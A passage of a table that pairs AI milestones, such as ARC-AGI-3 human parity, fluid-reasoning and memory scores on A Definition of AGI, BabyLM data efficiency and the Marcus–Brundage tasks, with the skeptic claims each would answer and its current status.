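| Human parity in moves on ARC-AGI-3 | Models need far more experience than people to learn a new task | A trained model can learn a small game as efficiently as people | Passed with the Provider Adapter |
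| Full marks for on-the-spot reasoning in *A Definition of AGI* | Models lack fluid intelligence | Reasoning on new problems at the level of an educated adult | 7 out of 10 for GPT-5; no newer score |
| Any marks for long-term memory storage on the same scale | Models cannot keep learning after training | Some lasting memory without outside tools | 0 out of 10 for GPT-5; no newer score |
| Newer models clearly beat older ones on the first day of ARC-AGI-4 | Gains come only from practising for known tests | Some of the improvement carries over to a new kind of task | Test planned for early 2027 |
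| A model trained on 100 million words matches a ten-year-old in language and learning | Models need far more language than children | Human-like data efficiency in language | Not reached; BabyLM models do well on narrower tests |
| A 158-fold saving on the same training text | Training has not become meaningfully more data-efficient | Half of a 25,000-fold gap closed on a logarithmic scale | Not reached; about 13- to 16-fold in small experiments |
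| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | AI lacks general intelligence | Strong evidence of generality, by agreement of both bettors | Open until the end of 2027 |
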